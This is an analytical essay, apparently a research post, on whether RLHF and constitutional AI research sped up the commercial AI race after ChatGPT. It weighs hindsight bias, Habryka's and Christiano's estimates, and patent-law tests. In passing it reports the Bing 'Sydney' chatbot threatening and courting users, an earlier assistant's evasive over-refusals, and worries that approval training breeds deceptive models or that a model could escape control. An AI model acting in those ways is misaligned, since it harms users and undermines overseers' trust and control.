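The outsiders should now be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red. But their estimate of the insiders' confidence after the private draw alone should rise only from 50% to about 56%. There is a 62.5% chance that the private ball was also red, which would have made the insiders 75% confident. Otherwise, they were 25% confident. A critic who assumes that researchers in 2020 must have been nearly as sure of RLHF's commercial value as everyone was by 2023 makes the same mistake as an outsider who assumes the insiders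 were already 75% confident.

The outcome has no bearing on whether a risk of a given size was worth taking. Wittlin describes a father who looks after his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. He was just as imprudent if he won. ChatGPT's success can help a reviewer estimate how large the risk looked in 2020, but it can't show whether a risk of that size was worth taking for the sake of alignment research.

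### What psychologists had already allowed for

In *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), Mikkel Gerken objects that Hedden underrates the psychologists. Gerken restates Hedden's main points as two principles and argues that researchers in this field often recognise them, use them in their explanations and design experiments around them. He concludes that there is ample evidence of both biases.

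The older literature supports him on the first point. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to exclude the "appropriate indirect role" that an outcome can play as a clue to what the decision-maker knew. Fischhoff has described his contribution as devising tasks that separated the bias from genuine learning. Reid Hastie and colleagues ran the derailment experiment that Hedden uses as an example, and even they granted, in a passage Wittlin quotes, that such learning often "should not be called an error or a bias at all".

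The early experiments may have dealt with only one of Hedden's reasons. Baron and Hershey point out that when Fischhoff's students guessed what other students would say, everyone had read the same passage, so the others had no information that the guessers lacked. But the guessers could still have been unsure how strongly the passage supported each ending, and believing that one ending was true could have helped them decide.

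To justify the rise from 33.8% to 57.2% for a British victory over the Gurkhas, the formula for the justified rise implies that a typical student would have had to be torn, roughly, between thinking the passage supported a 6% chance and thinking it supported a 62% chance. That is a lot of uncertainty, but perhaps not an absurd amount for an unfamiliar war. The four groups' figures for the endings they were told added up to 171%, which isn't incoherent, since each group had learned something different.

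Hedden's argument is much weaker against experiments that fix the probabilities. Nobody can learn how risky a fair roulette wheel is from one spin, so learning can't explain the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found with gambles. The errors people make when they recall their own recorded predictions are also hard to defend. Gerken therefore seems right that both biases exist, but it remains unclear how much of the increase is a mistake when evidence is incomplete and hard to interpret, as it is with RLHF.

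Whether outcomes are evidence of what was foreseeable also affects what to do about hindsight bias. Hedden worries that hiding outcomes from jurors, or telling them to think of reasons to expect the opposite, could make their judgments less accurate. Sanchirico adds that if people learn legitimately from outcomes but learn too little, an irrational bias in the same direction might happen to correct the error. Hedden accepts, however, that people may revise their estimates too much, or revise them to protect their self-esteem.

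Christiano's defenders therefore can't dismiss a critic just because the critic's estimate rose after ChatGPT. They would have to show that it rose more than uncertainty about the earlier evidence could justify. The critic needs to say which interpretations of the 2020 evidence were still possible and how plausible each was without knowing the outcome. A critic whose estimate went from 30% to 80% would find that very hard.

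## How much of the race depended on these techniques

Christiano at first found Habryka's guess that ChatGPT was worth $10 billion of AI research spending totally unreasonable, but a few comments later he more or less accepted it. The two had been comparing the $10 billion with different totals. After clearing that up, they still disagreed about how much extra investment speeds up AI and how well ChatGPT would have done if OpenAI had trained it some other way.

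### Ten billion dollars

Habryka was counting all the money that companies and investors would put into AI in 2023, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion of that would go to startups and other new organisations, and companies such as Google and Microsoft would spend the rest internally. Christiano had assumed a much narrower category of spending. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of that size.

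Another commenter thought the totals were too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion, the commenter reasoned, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment, when such companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. The commenter guessed that the major companies together invested about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, which would raise ChatGPT's share to almost 7%. But if Habryka overestimated the total, he may have overestimated the $10 billion too.

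Christiano also complained that Habryka was giving one product too much credit. Investment in 2023 depended on many other things, including the existence of OpenAI, Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively, and the surprising success of the transformer, the network design that these models use. Christiano thought that if each of them got credit on the same scale, the effects would add up to far more than the actual investment.

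He later noticed a flaw in this objection. When influences are independent, their squares add up, not their sizes. Suppose AI investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below what people expect. Then

100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

so there is room for 100 separate influences that each move investment by $10 billion one way or the other. ChatGPT could have had the effect Habryka claimed and still account for only 1% of the variance.

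In early February 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. Habryka had not expected anything so extreme, and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. That was a reasonable response to the new evidence, but the number of users can't show how much of ChatGPT's popularity came from RLHF.

Christiano preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT's launch had moved forward, and by how long. He thought the launch had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought in an extra $10 billion of investment a year, and GPT-4 would have done the same from its release, then launching ChatGPT added only about $3 billion in total.

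### From dollars to weeks

Both men then estimated how much later powerful AI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks, and Habryka said eight to sixteen.

If progress were proportional to spending, a year with 2% to 5% more spending would produce 1 to 2.5 extra weeks of progress. Extra spending has diminishing returns, so Christiano guessed that the gain would be less than a week if investment rose for only one year, and one or two weeks if the increase was more general. His final range is a little higher because he thought ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways.

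Habryka started from the same increase in investment but expected it to have a larger effect. He thought much of the money would go directly towards building highly general AI, and guessed that this made it three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment. He also thought that early investment would attract more, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had made competition between companies far worse.

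| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of that money, compared with ordinary AI investment | No adjustment | 3–5 times as large |
| Effects on competition | Some further acceleration | A small chance of a very large effect |
| Delay if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so this assumption alone accounts for much of the gap. Habryka acknowledged that it had little support, saying that in the past he had "randomly guessed" at a factor of ten between research on general AI and ordinary applications, with huge uncertainty.

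These figures estimate the effect of cancelling one product launch, not the effect of RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If that means RLHF contributed a tenth of the impact, an illustrative number, its share would be less than three days on his figures. The two men therefore disagree much more about RLHF than about ChatGPT.

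Without RLHF, more than ChatGPT's launch would have been different. OpenAI spent about six months training GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing it. Christiano argued that GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to AI by March 2023 if ChatGPT had not. That argument applies to a world without RLHF only if some other method would have made GPT-4 fit to release by then.

Counting weeks also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the labs then in the lead, and expected regulation to be harder once both had committed to AI. A commenter replied that huge companies often welcome regulation that costs their smaller rivals more, and that a sudden run of disruptive AI products could increase public support for regulation. Christiano agreed that the number of people entering the field probably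 mattered more than the timing.

### What made ChatGPT different

Habryka at first mistakenly said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a more capable model, trained it for conversation, and put it on a free website anyone could use. ChatGPT also seemed to keep track of longer conversations. Christiano thought the most important differences were the conversational training and the easy access, which together let many people discover how good language models had become.

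Christiano's main evidence that RLHF itself mattered less was a comparison of two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI had trained the older one, text-davinci-002, by imitation and had sold it since about March 2022. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested real but modest improvements.

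People who had used the models disagreed about which step brought the biggest improvement. One, who had worked with them most days for a year, found that it came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and that the next step was much less clear. But text-davinci-002 had a better underlying model as well as better training. Another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive as a conversation partner, then tried ChatGPT on the day it came out and quickly felt that it was far better. This user doubted that a convenient website could explain the excitement about ChatGPT, but admitted that they might have prompted the older model badly.

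A more serious limitation of the comparison is that text-davinci-002 had also been trained using human ratings. The examples it learned to imitate included outputs from OpenAI's own models that human reviewers had rated highest. Researchers disagree about whether to call this reinforcement learning. Either way, the difference between the two models shows what a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm added to this simpler method. It doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had trained language models on human ratings at all.

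So a critic can accept that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better and still argue that safety researchers made the commercial chatbot possible, if those researchers were also responsible for the general practice of training models on people's ratings. Their responsibility for that practice would be harder to establish, because it is simple and older than OpenAI.

The people who built ChatGPT have mostly stressed factors other than these techniques. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus of OpenAI said ChatGPT used the same language model as InstructGPT, and that the conversational data the team added "had a big positive impact". John Schulman, who led the project, said the two models' raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not very different, but ChatGPT was easier to use. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, told the investment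 firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models available to developers were fundamentally the same technology, perhaps with a small difference because of RLHF.

These remarks help to explain why ChatGPT became famous when InstructGPT had not. They are weak evidence about how much RLHF mattered, because OpenAI had used it for both. RLHF can't explain why one became famous and the other didn't, but it may still have been necessary for ChatGPT's success.

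### How hard it would have been to do without

Schulman came closer to answering the question about RLHF in May 2024, when Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for training its models. He said not exactly. Assuming GPT-3.5 had been available, training it once on conversations written by people would not have been enough, because it is hard for a model to match even very good examples perfectly. But developers could have had people edit the model's own answers, trained it on the edited versions, and repeated this several times. He thought the result could have been "pretty close", though the process would have been "non-trivial".

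Schulman's view falls between Habryka's and Christiano's. It is fairly credible, since he invented the algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF and has little reason to play down its importance. But he was describing what people could have done once they knew that a chatbot like ChatGPT was worth the effort. He also pointed out that the procedure he described looks a bit like reinforcement learning.

How much each ingredient contributed is a separate question from how hard it was to replace. Suppose ChatGPT needed a strong model, training on human ratings, conversational data and free access, and would have failed if any one had been missing. Each ingredient would then be responsible for the whole success, and their shares would add up to 400%. To find out how much difference one of them made in the end, we would need to know how soon something else could have replaced it.

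The chat window may have been the main reason for ChatGPT's sudden popularity, but it is easy to build, so its absence could hardly have delayed a determined company for long. Training a model as strong as GPT-3.5 took a great deal of computing power, and few organisations could have done it. RLHF was probably between the two in difficulty. Schulman didn't say how long his alternative, repeated rounds of editing, would have taken, but it sounds more like months of extra work than years.

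Techniques that were easy to replace might still not have been replaced quickly. Text-davinci-002 was on sale for about eight months before ChatGPT, and no outside developer turned it into a comparable success. Habryka made a similar point, that no unconnected laboratory had built its own RLHF system. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument. Christiano replied that the models had improved a lot in the meantime. If earlier models were too weak to make a good product, companies had less reason to train them carefully.

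Average quality may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter guessed that RLHF did little to improve a chatbot's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and that a company's decision to launch depends heavily on the bad ones. Two models can answer ordinary questions almost equally well, even if one goes badly wrong as soon as users try to provoke it. Habryka thought fear of such failures had been the biggest obstacle to earlier chatbots, and in February 2023 he believed he had found a real example.

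### The Bing chatbot

That month Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. In long conversations it argued with users, threatened some of them and made romantic advances to others. Users discovered that its internal codename was Sydney. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, at one point to five exchanges.

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Microsoft had skipped RLHF when it built Sydney. He argued that it could not have reproduced OpenAI's whole system in the two and a half months since ChatGPT's launch, whereas training a model on sample conversations was quick and simple. Sydney's behaviour also seemed consistent with this. It repeated itself as raw language models do, and once a conversation went wrong it tended to get worse, while ChatGPT would usually recover. Habryka concluded that Sydney was roughly what a company could build with the next best method,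 and that it was "economically unviable". If so, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

More evidence about Sydney's training has since appeared, and most of it supports Gwern. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot used an early version of GPT-4. Sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on that version without training it further. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, said her team had tested the chatbot and improved it through fine-tuning, but did not mention reinforcement learning. On March 1, Mikhail Parakhin of the Bing team wrote that newly released chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". He was describing an update made after the worst incidents, so this doesn't show that the original version had RLHF.

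However, Charles Duhigg wrote in a later *New Yorker* article, based largely on Microsoft sources, that the company had used RLHF to make its version of GPT-4 safer, with hundreds of workers choosing between pairs of answers. Gwern suspects that the article mixed up work done before the launch with repairs made afterwards, though he allows that Microsoft might have used RLHF so badly that nobody noticed. The most likely reading is that Sydney had little or no RLHF at launch, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

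Even if Gwern is right, Sydney is a poor test of what careful training without RLHF could have achieved. It used a larger and less finished model than ChatGPT. It could also search the web during a conversation, so it soon began reading articles about its own strange behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. A commenter replying to Habryka observed that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, a chatbot from early 2022, did not repeat themselves as Sydney did, although neither used RLHF. The commenter took this as a sign that Microsoft had simply done a poor job. Habryka found this plausible but was somewhat sceptical, and offered to bet that Sydney would still have far worse failures than ChatGPT after more training of the same kind.

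Haste after ChatGPT's success may be only part of the explanation. According to a press report, *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*, test users in India complained in November 2022 that Sydney was rude, almost exactly as later users did. Microsoft therefore had some warning before ChatGPT's popularity put it under pressure.

Sydney is also a problem for Habryka's larger argument. If Sydney had no RLHF, then Microsoft was willing to release a chatbot without it, and to keep that chatbot available with restrictions after it embarrassed the company. RLHF would then have improved chatbots, but a large company would not have needed it to join the race. Habryka could answer that Microsoft hurried only because ChatGPT, which did have RLHF, had shown how popular a chatbot could be.

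That answer is only partly right, because Microsoft's plans predated ChatGPT. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, OpenAI showed Microsoft a model more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, which led Microsoft to look for ways to put it into Bing. Microsoft was still working on this when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT's launch, and some employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Microsoft would probably have released some AI search product in 2023 in any case, although perhaps later and with less urgency.

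### How Anthropic trained a model with a constitution

Constitutional AI came too late to have prompted ChatGPT's launch. Any later effect on the race would depend on how much human work the method replaced.

Bai and colleagues started with a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost anything. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then showed the model one of 16 written principles and asked it to explain what was wrong with its answer and write a better one. The new answer said that getting into the neighbour's wifi would invade their privacy and strongly advised against it.

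They collected 182,831 requests of this kind, about a quarter written by people and the rest by a model. They had the model revise its answer to each request four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. They then trained a fresh language model to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests to keep it useful. The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. With large models, skipping the criticism and revising directly worked almost as well.

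The researchers then used reinforcement learning. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a separate model was asked, in a multiple-choice question, which answer was better according to one of the principles. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, which worked much better than recording only its choice. They combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so an AI model supplied about 57% of the total.

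Bai and colleagues tested the result by having workers talk to two models at once and choose the better response at each step. The workers judged the new model significantly less harmful than models that Anthropic had trained on human judgments of harm, and it lost little in helpfulness. It was also almost never evasive, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant had often refused to discuss controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

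Part of this improvement came from a change in the instructions. The workers who supplied the earlier human judgments had tended to reward evasive answers because they were harmless. For the new tests, the researchers told workers to choose a thoughtful refusal over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This put the older approach at a disadvantage, because its data had been collected under the old standard. Human judgments collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap. With too much training, the new method also made the model harsh or preachy, and the model would add to its replies that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

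### What constitutional AI could have changed

Constitutional AI could have made good chatbots cheaper to train. Bai and colleagues listed shorter development time among their aims, because a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can edit the principles instead of collecting thousands of new human judgments. The saving in the paper was limited because Anthropic still used people to judge helpfulness, which is most of what customers pay for. The method also started from a model trained with RLHF, so any contribution it made to the race depended partly on RLHF.

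Constitutional AI could also have made Anthropic a stronger competitor. An assistant that explains its objections and continues the conversation is easier to sell than one that keeps saying it can't answer. But Anthropic could already train a harmless assistant with human feedback, and it knew why that assistant was evasive. A critic who blames constitutional AI for Anthropic's later success would need to show that the company could not have fixed the evasiveness by giving its workers better instructions.

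The largest effect may have come from the general idea of letting AI models rate other models' outputs, which Bai and colleagues used for a narrow purpose. If developers in 2025 and 2026 depend on AI ratings for every kind of task, including work too long or difficult for people to check, AI feedback may matter much more to the race than it did in 2022. The paper deserves blame or credit only for the part of this that would have happened later, or not at all, without it.

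There are signs that other people would have thought of training models on AI judgments. Christiano recalls that his team at OpenAI discussed using a model's predictions of human judgments instead of collecting new ones. When Bird's team at Microsoft was preparing the Bing chatbot, it rewrote guidelines for expert human reviewers as instructions for an OpenAI model, then used the model to grade thousands of simulated conversations. Microsoft described this as a way to test the chatbot, which is different from training on the grades, but training on them would be only a small further step. Microsoft was doing this work within about two months of Anthropic's paper.

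The case against constitutional AI is also less developed than the case against RLHF. Ngo's main complaint about constitutional AI concerns alignment, and would stand even if the method had no effect on the race. Nielsen's broader charge would apply to it. Habryka's reasoning about commercial obstacles would too, since the method makes a chatbot less likely to embarrass its owner. But his 2023 estimates were about ChatGPT and RLHF, and they don't simply carry over to a method that OpenAI did not use for ChatGPT.

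### How the outcome distorts both answers

Knowing that a race followed ChatGPT makes it easy to overstate the launch's role. Halpern (2023), in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet*, recounts that the chatbot had a million users within five days, and that Google released Bard, Microsoft put OpenAI's model into Bing and Meta introduced LLaMA shortly afterwards. These events all happened, but their order makes ChatGPT look like the cause of the releases that followed. Microsoft had begun planning its product months before the launch, and Google had already built chatbots that it hadn't released. ChatGPT may have changed when these companies acted and how much they spent, without being the reason they had something to release.

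The same thing can happen when people judge RLHF's part in ChatGPT. RLHF has a name, a series of papers and a few well-known inventors, so people can easily pick it out as the cause. The decision to make the website free has no comparable history. Even Habryka, who knew the field well, overlooked the other differences in his first comment.

Hindsight can also make the race look inevitable. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, quotes Schulman as saying that "with full hindsight" a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If he is right, a chatbot of that quality was possible for three or four years before anybody made one, so knowing that something can be built is a poor guide to when somebody will build it. Someone defending the safety researchers might cite his remark as evidence that ChatGPT was bound to appear soon whatever they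 did, but it is better evidence against that view.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a different sense of inevitability in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Asked whether OpenAI could have come about in any other way, he replied that he could not see another way to get to where the company was. He was talking about the company's own path, including its unusual structure. If that path was the only one, every step along it was essential, and researchers who contributed a step would bear more responsibility for the result. But a person who thinks the result itself was inevitable will conclude that no single step mattered, because another would have led to the same place.

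Both feelings can come from knowing how things turned out, and neither is an estimate. A claim that something would have happened anyway is useful only if it specifies roughly when it would have happened and who would have done it. Christiano's suggestion that GPT-4 would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT meets this standard fairly well. Schulman says that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI's staff were so excited by early versions that they forgot about the chatbot for a while. OpenAI already had a stronger model and meant to release it, so cancelling ChatGPT would probably not have delayed the public's discovery of language models by more than several months.

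Christiano's other claim, that somebody was definitely going to develop RLHF sooner or later, is probably true but much less precise, since "later" could mean 2021 or 2025. Nothing comparable to a finished GPT-4 was ready to replace the research he began in 2017. The most plausible substitutes were simpler ways of training on human ratings, which OpenAI was using by 2022, and the repeated editing that Schulman described. Both suggest a delay of months if companies already had strong models and wanted to sell them. But some of the same safety researchers had also helped to build those models, and we can't estimate from Habryka's or Christiano's figures how much the answer would change if their work on scaling were removed as well as RLHF.

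## What the record from before ChatGPT can prove

Anyone who blames the developers of RLHF for not expecting its effects needs to know what people thought beforehand, and much of the argument about that relies on memory. Habryka remembers Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that if RLHF were a commercial bottleneck, people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering and suggested checking their old comments, since some of the conversations had taken place online.

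Christiano neither confirmed nor denied making this argument. He replied that RLHF was always going to be developed, and that his team had worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially". The two accounts may not conflict, since someone could believe in 2021 both that RLHF was not yet worth much to companies and that the companies would develop it once it was.

The exact wording matters because each version would support a different conclusion. If Christiano argued that RLHF could not be a commercial bottleneck, he had considered the danger and misjudged it. If he said only that RLHF did not matter commercially yet, he may have been right at the time. If the subject hardly came up, a critic could say he should have thought about it more.

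Neither man can settle this by trying harder to remember, because people's memories of their predictions, unlike dated comments, drift towards what happened. In a LessWrong thread, *To be fair, the alignment community has caused some confusion*, people tried to work out when AI companies had started to describe some models as more "aligned" than others. One of them remembered discussions of OpenAI's announcements but wasn't sure when they had happened. Documents showed that OpenAI had used the word this way in a 2021 paper on its Codex model, and again when it released InstructGPT in January 2022. The commenter had remembered the right company but was unsure of the date, which matters most in a dispute about foresight.

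A public comment shows that at least one person had an idea by a certain date, but not that the idea was common or that the people now being criticized had come across it. OpenAI's internal messages would reveal more about what its researchers expected, but most of them are not public.

### Four statements from 2022

Some statements date from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short post on an MIT Media Lab alumni site, a researcher wrote of InstructGPT, "I think it'll be a big deal," and added that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested" because the model performed as well as one with about 100 times as many parameters. The post is undated, but the researcher described InstructGPT as recently published, so it almost certainly comes from the first months of 2022.

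In August 2022 Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, published *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He thought the release of GPT-3 had produced "somewhat of a competitive spirit around large language models". He didn't think OpenAI had predicted this, and believed it would have been "challenging, but not impossible, to foresee". Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 Hilton added a note saying that he no longer held many of the opinions in it, and that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. The note is a reason to distrust what the post says in the company's favour. The remark about GPT-3 is more credible because it was awkward for an employee to admit.

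In the discussion under Hilton's post, Habryka and Christiano argued about WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet and that OpenAI had also trained partly on human ratings. Habryka thought WebGPT was speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI more than almost any other work he had seen, partly because it "could very drastically increase economical returns from AI". He also guessed that the average OpenAI researcher sped up its arrival about ten times as much as one at a rival such as DeepMind.

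Christiano disagreed. He thought almost all of the acceleration came from building more powerful models or from "products that generate $ and hype and further investment". He accepted that research could also do harm indirectly, by helping OpenAI succeed or raise money. If he counted such effects, he wrote, he would probably judge WebGPT by "what % of OpenAI's activities" it was. Habryka estimated that it took up 4% or 5% of the research staff. So three months before ChatGPT, Christiano accepted that research could speed up AI by making OpenAI richer, but he didn't expect WebGPT to do this more than the company's average project.

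A warning is most useful to someone deciding what to work on if it specifies how the harm would happen, how large it would be and when to expect it.

| Statement | How the effect would come about | How large | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* | Small models perform as well as large ones | "A big deal" | Not stated |
| Hilton, on GPT-3 | Releasing a model draws in competitors | A significant increase in attention | Already happening |
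| Habryka, on WebGPT | Models that browse the web earn more money | Possibly very large | Not stated |
| Christiano, on WebGPT | Research helps OpenAI succeed or raise money | In proportion to the project's size | Not stated |

Nobody predicted that a chatbot trained with RLHF would start a race within a year. Christiano's remark about products and hype comes closest to describing what happened, but he made it to explain why research like WebGPT mattered less. Habryka was right to expect large returns, but he worried most about the model's ability to act on the internet, which ChatGPT lacked at launch. This doesn't make his forecast wrong, since he gave no deadline and browsing models could have become profitable later.

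The exchange supports Habryka's claim that before ChatGPT he was worrying about the commercial effects of alignment research. It does not contain the argument about bottlenecks, so it can't confirm his memory of what Christiano told him.

All four statements also come from 2022, more than a year after Christiano had left OpenAI. They are relevant to the decisions of people who were still working on RLHF that year, but they can't show what Christiano should have known in 2017. To show that, a critic would need a warning from about 2017, or evidence available then that would have led a reasonable person to the same conclusion.

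### Signals and noise

Anyone who searches old discussions today knows which words to look for. Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), her study of why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised the United States. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, from September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships were in which parts of the harbour. After the attack, the request looked like preparation for an air raid. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and American officials had evidence pointing to an attack on the Soviet Union or in Southeast Asia.

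Wohlstetter used "signals" for the clues that pointed to the real attack and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading ones. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. Before the attack, the officials could not sort the messages this way because they did not know what was going to happen.

The discussion under Hilton's post was similarly noisy. One commenter's argument that RLHF was basically capabilities work sounds prophetic now, but he wasn't predicting a popular chatbot. He mainly objected that training on human approval would select for models that deceive people. Much of the argument about WebGPT concerned whether a model with internet access might do damage or escape control. Christiano's remark about hype takes up part of one sentence. A researcher who took the whole discussion seriously that August would have had several dangers to worry about and little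 reason to pick out the one that mattered by December.

It was also hard to tell before ChatGPT which methods would speed up AI capabilities. Safety researchers were developing several, including RLHF, debate, iterated amplification and training on deliberately difficult examples. Any of these alignment methods might in principle have made AI easier to sell, but by the end of 2022 only RLHF had been part of a famous product. Christiano had expected debate to give interesting results with much smaller models than it turned out to need, so a critic who warned in 2018 that debate would soon speed up AI would have been wrong, at least about the timing.

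MIRI kept some of its research private, partly out of concern that it might advance capabilities, but announced in 2020 that the work had largely failed. It is hard to judge whether the concern was justified. It seems to have been a false alarm, but if the research had succeeded, secrecy might have prevented the harm and made the concern look just as unnecessary.

To judge whether someone had foresight, we should look at their predictions about all the methods. Suppose there were five, and only one, RLHF, sped up the race. One forecaster had given each method a 60% chance of doing so, and another had given each a 20% chance. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

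| Forecast for every method | Score on RLHF alone | Average score on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.32 |
| 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16 |

The more worried forecaster looks four times as good on RLHF alone, but the calmer one does twice as well over all five methods. Neither had any particular insight into RLHF, because each gave it the same probability as the other four methods. A critic who deserves credit for insight would have rated RLHF as more dangerous than debate or amplification, and explained why, before ChatGPT.

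Habryka may have done this. He says he based his earlier arguments on the details of RLHF and on what was stopping companies from selling language models, which is more specific than a general worry that alignment research might speed up AI. If he wrote any of those arguments down before the launch, they would be much better evidence of foresight than the exchange about WebGPT.

The same test applies to the defence of safety research. Someone who always predicted that a safety method would have little commercial effect would have been right about most methods and wrong about RLHF. Those predictions would still be a poor guide to policy if RLHF did more harm than all the other methods combined.

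### How patent courts guard against hindsight

People's actions can also be evidence of what they expected, even if they never wrote it down. Patent law has long used conduct this way. In the United States, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious at the time to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Judges and jurors have to decide this years later, when they have already seen the finished invention.

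In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), the law professor Gregory Mandel tested how well people can set aside their knowledge of an invention when judging whether it was obvious. He gave mock jurors a description of a problem and the technology available to solve it, and told only some of them about the invention. In one case, the problem was how to teach people to throw different baseball pitches, and the invention was a ball with marks showing where to put the fingers. About a quarter of the jurors who hadn't learned of the invention thought a solution would have been obvious to a skilled person, compared with about three quarters of those who had. Mandel warned a third group against hindsight, and about two thirds of them still called the solution obvious. He found a similar pattern, with a somewhat smaller gap, in a second case about a fishing lure.

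Some of the gap may be legitimate learning from the outcome, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. The experiment also gives reason for caution when Christiano's defenders say "anyone would have thought of RLHF", because they are judging how obvious an invention was after having seen it.

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges could also look at the circumstances in which an invention appeared. If people had long needed a solution, or others had tried and failed to find one, the invention probably wasn't obvious. Courts also consider whether experts doubted that it would work. If other people independently came up with it at about the same time, that suggests it was obvious. Commercial success can count too, but the patent owner has to show that the invention caused it rather than, say, advertising. This is similar to the dispute over whether RLHF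 or the free website made ChatGPT popular.

For RLHF, this evidence bears on whether someone else would soon have developed the method and, separately, on whether its developers could have foreseen that it would help sell AI.

Whether there was a long-felt need depends on how broadly we describe the need. Companies had wanted a chatbot that wouldn't embarrass them since at least 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Described that way, the need went unmet for years, which suggests that the solution was hard to find. But the need for a language model that follows instructions became pressing only when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and OpenAI was testing InstructGPT models with customers by early 2021. That is too short a time to show that other companies could not have done the same.

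Few failed attempts by other companies are on record because few companies tried to train language models with RLHF. Habryka's observation that no unconnected laboratory had built its own system is evidence of inaction, which could have many causes. A company might not have thought of RLHF, or might have thought its models were too weak to be worth the trouble. Google had working chatbots that it chose not to release, so its inaction doesn't show that it lacked a method.

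Expert doubt is the strongest sign that RLHF was not obvious. Hassabis doubted the method, and Christiano remembers that most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 did too. Their doubts make it less likely that somebody else would have developed RLHF just as soon. The doubts also make it harder to argue that Christiano should have foreseen commercial success, though he had less reason to doubt the method than the others did. However, Christiano's account is a recollection from 2023, so it needs checking against older documents as much as Habryka's does.

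Several people were working on ideas similar to InstructGPT's at around the same time. In a LessWrong discussion soon after GPT-3's release, a commenter suggested that OpenAI improve the model by asking users whether its answers were correct, which the commenter thought might take "a few months of dedicated work on their API". In 2021 researchers at Google showed that training a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions made it better at tasks it hadn't seen, without any human ratings of its answers. The researcher who predicted that InstructGPT would be a big deal also mentioned former labmates who had worked on "a similar RLHF setup". This evidence supports Christiano's view that something like InstructGPT would have come along anyway, though it doesn't prove that another group was about to build it.

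### What rivals did after InstructGPT

InstructGPT was the clearest public sign before ChatGPT that RLHF had commercial value. OpenAI made it the default for developers in January 2022, which it probably wouldn't have done if customers had preferred the old models. From then on, any competitor could read that human feedback made a language model more useful and that the method had come from safety researchers.

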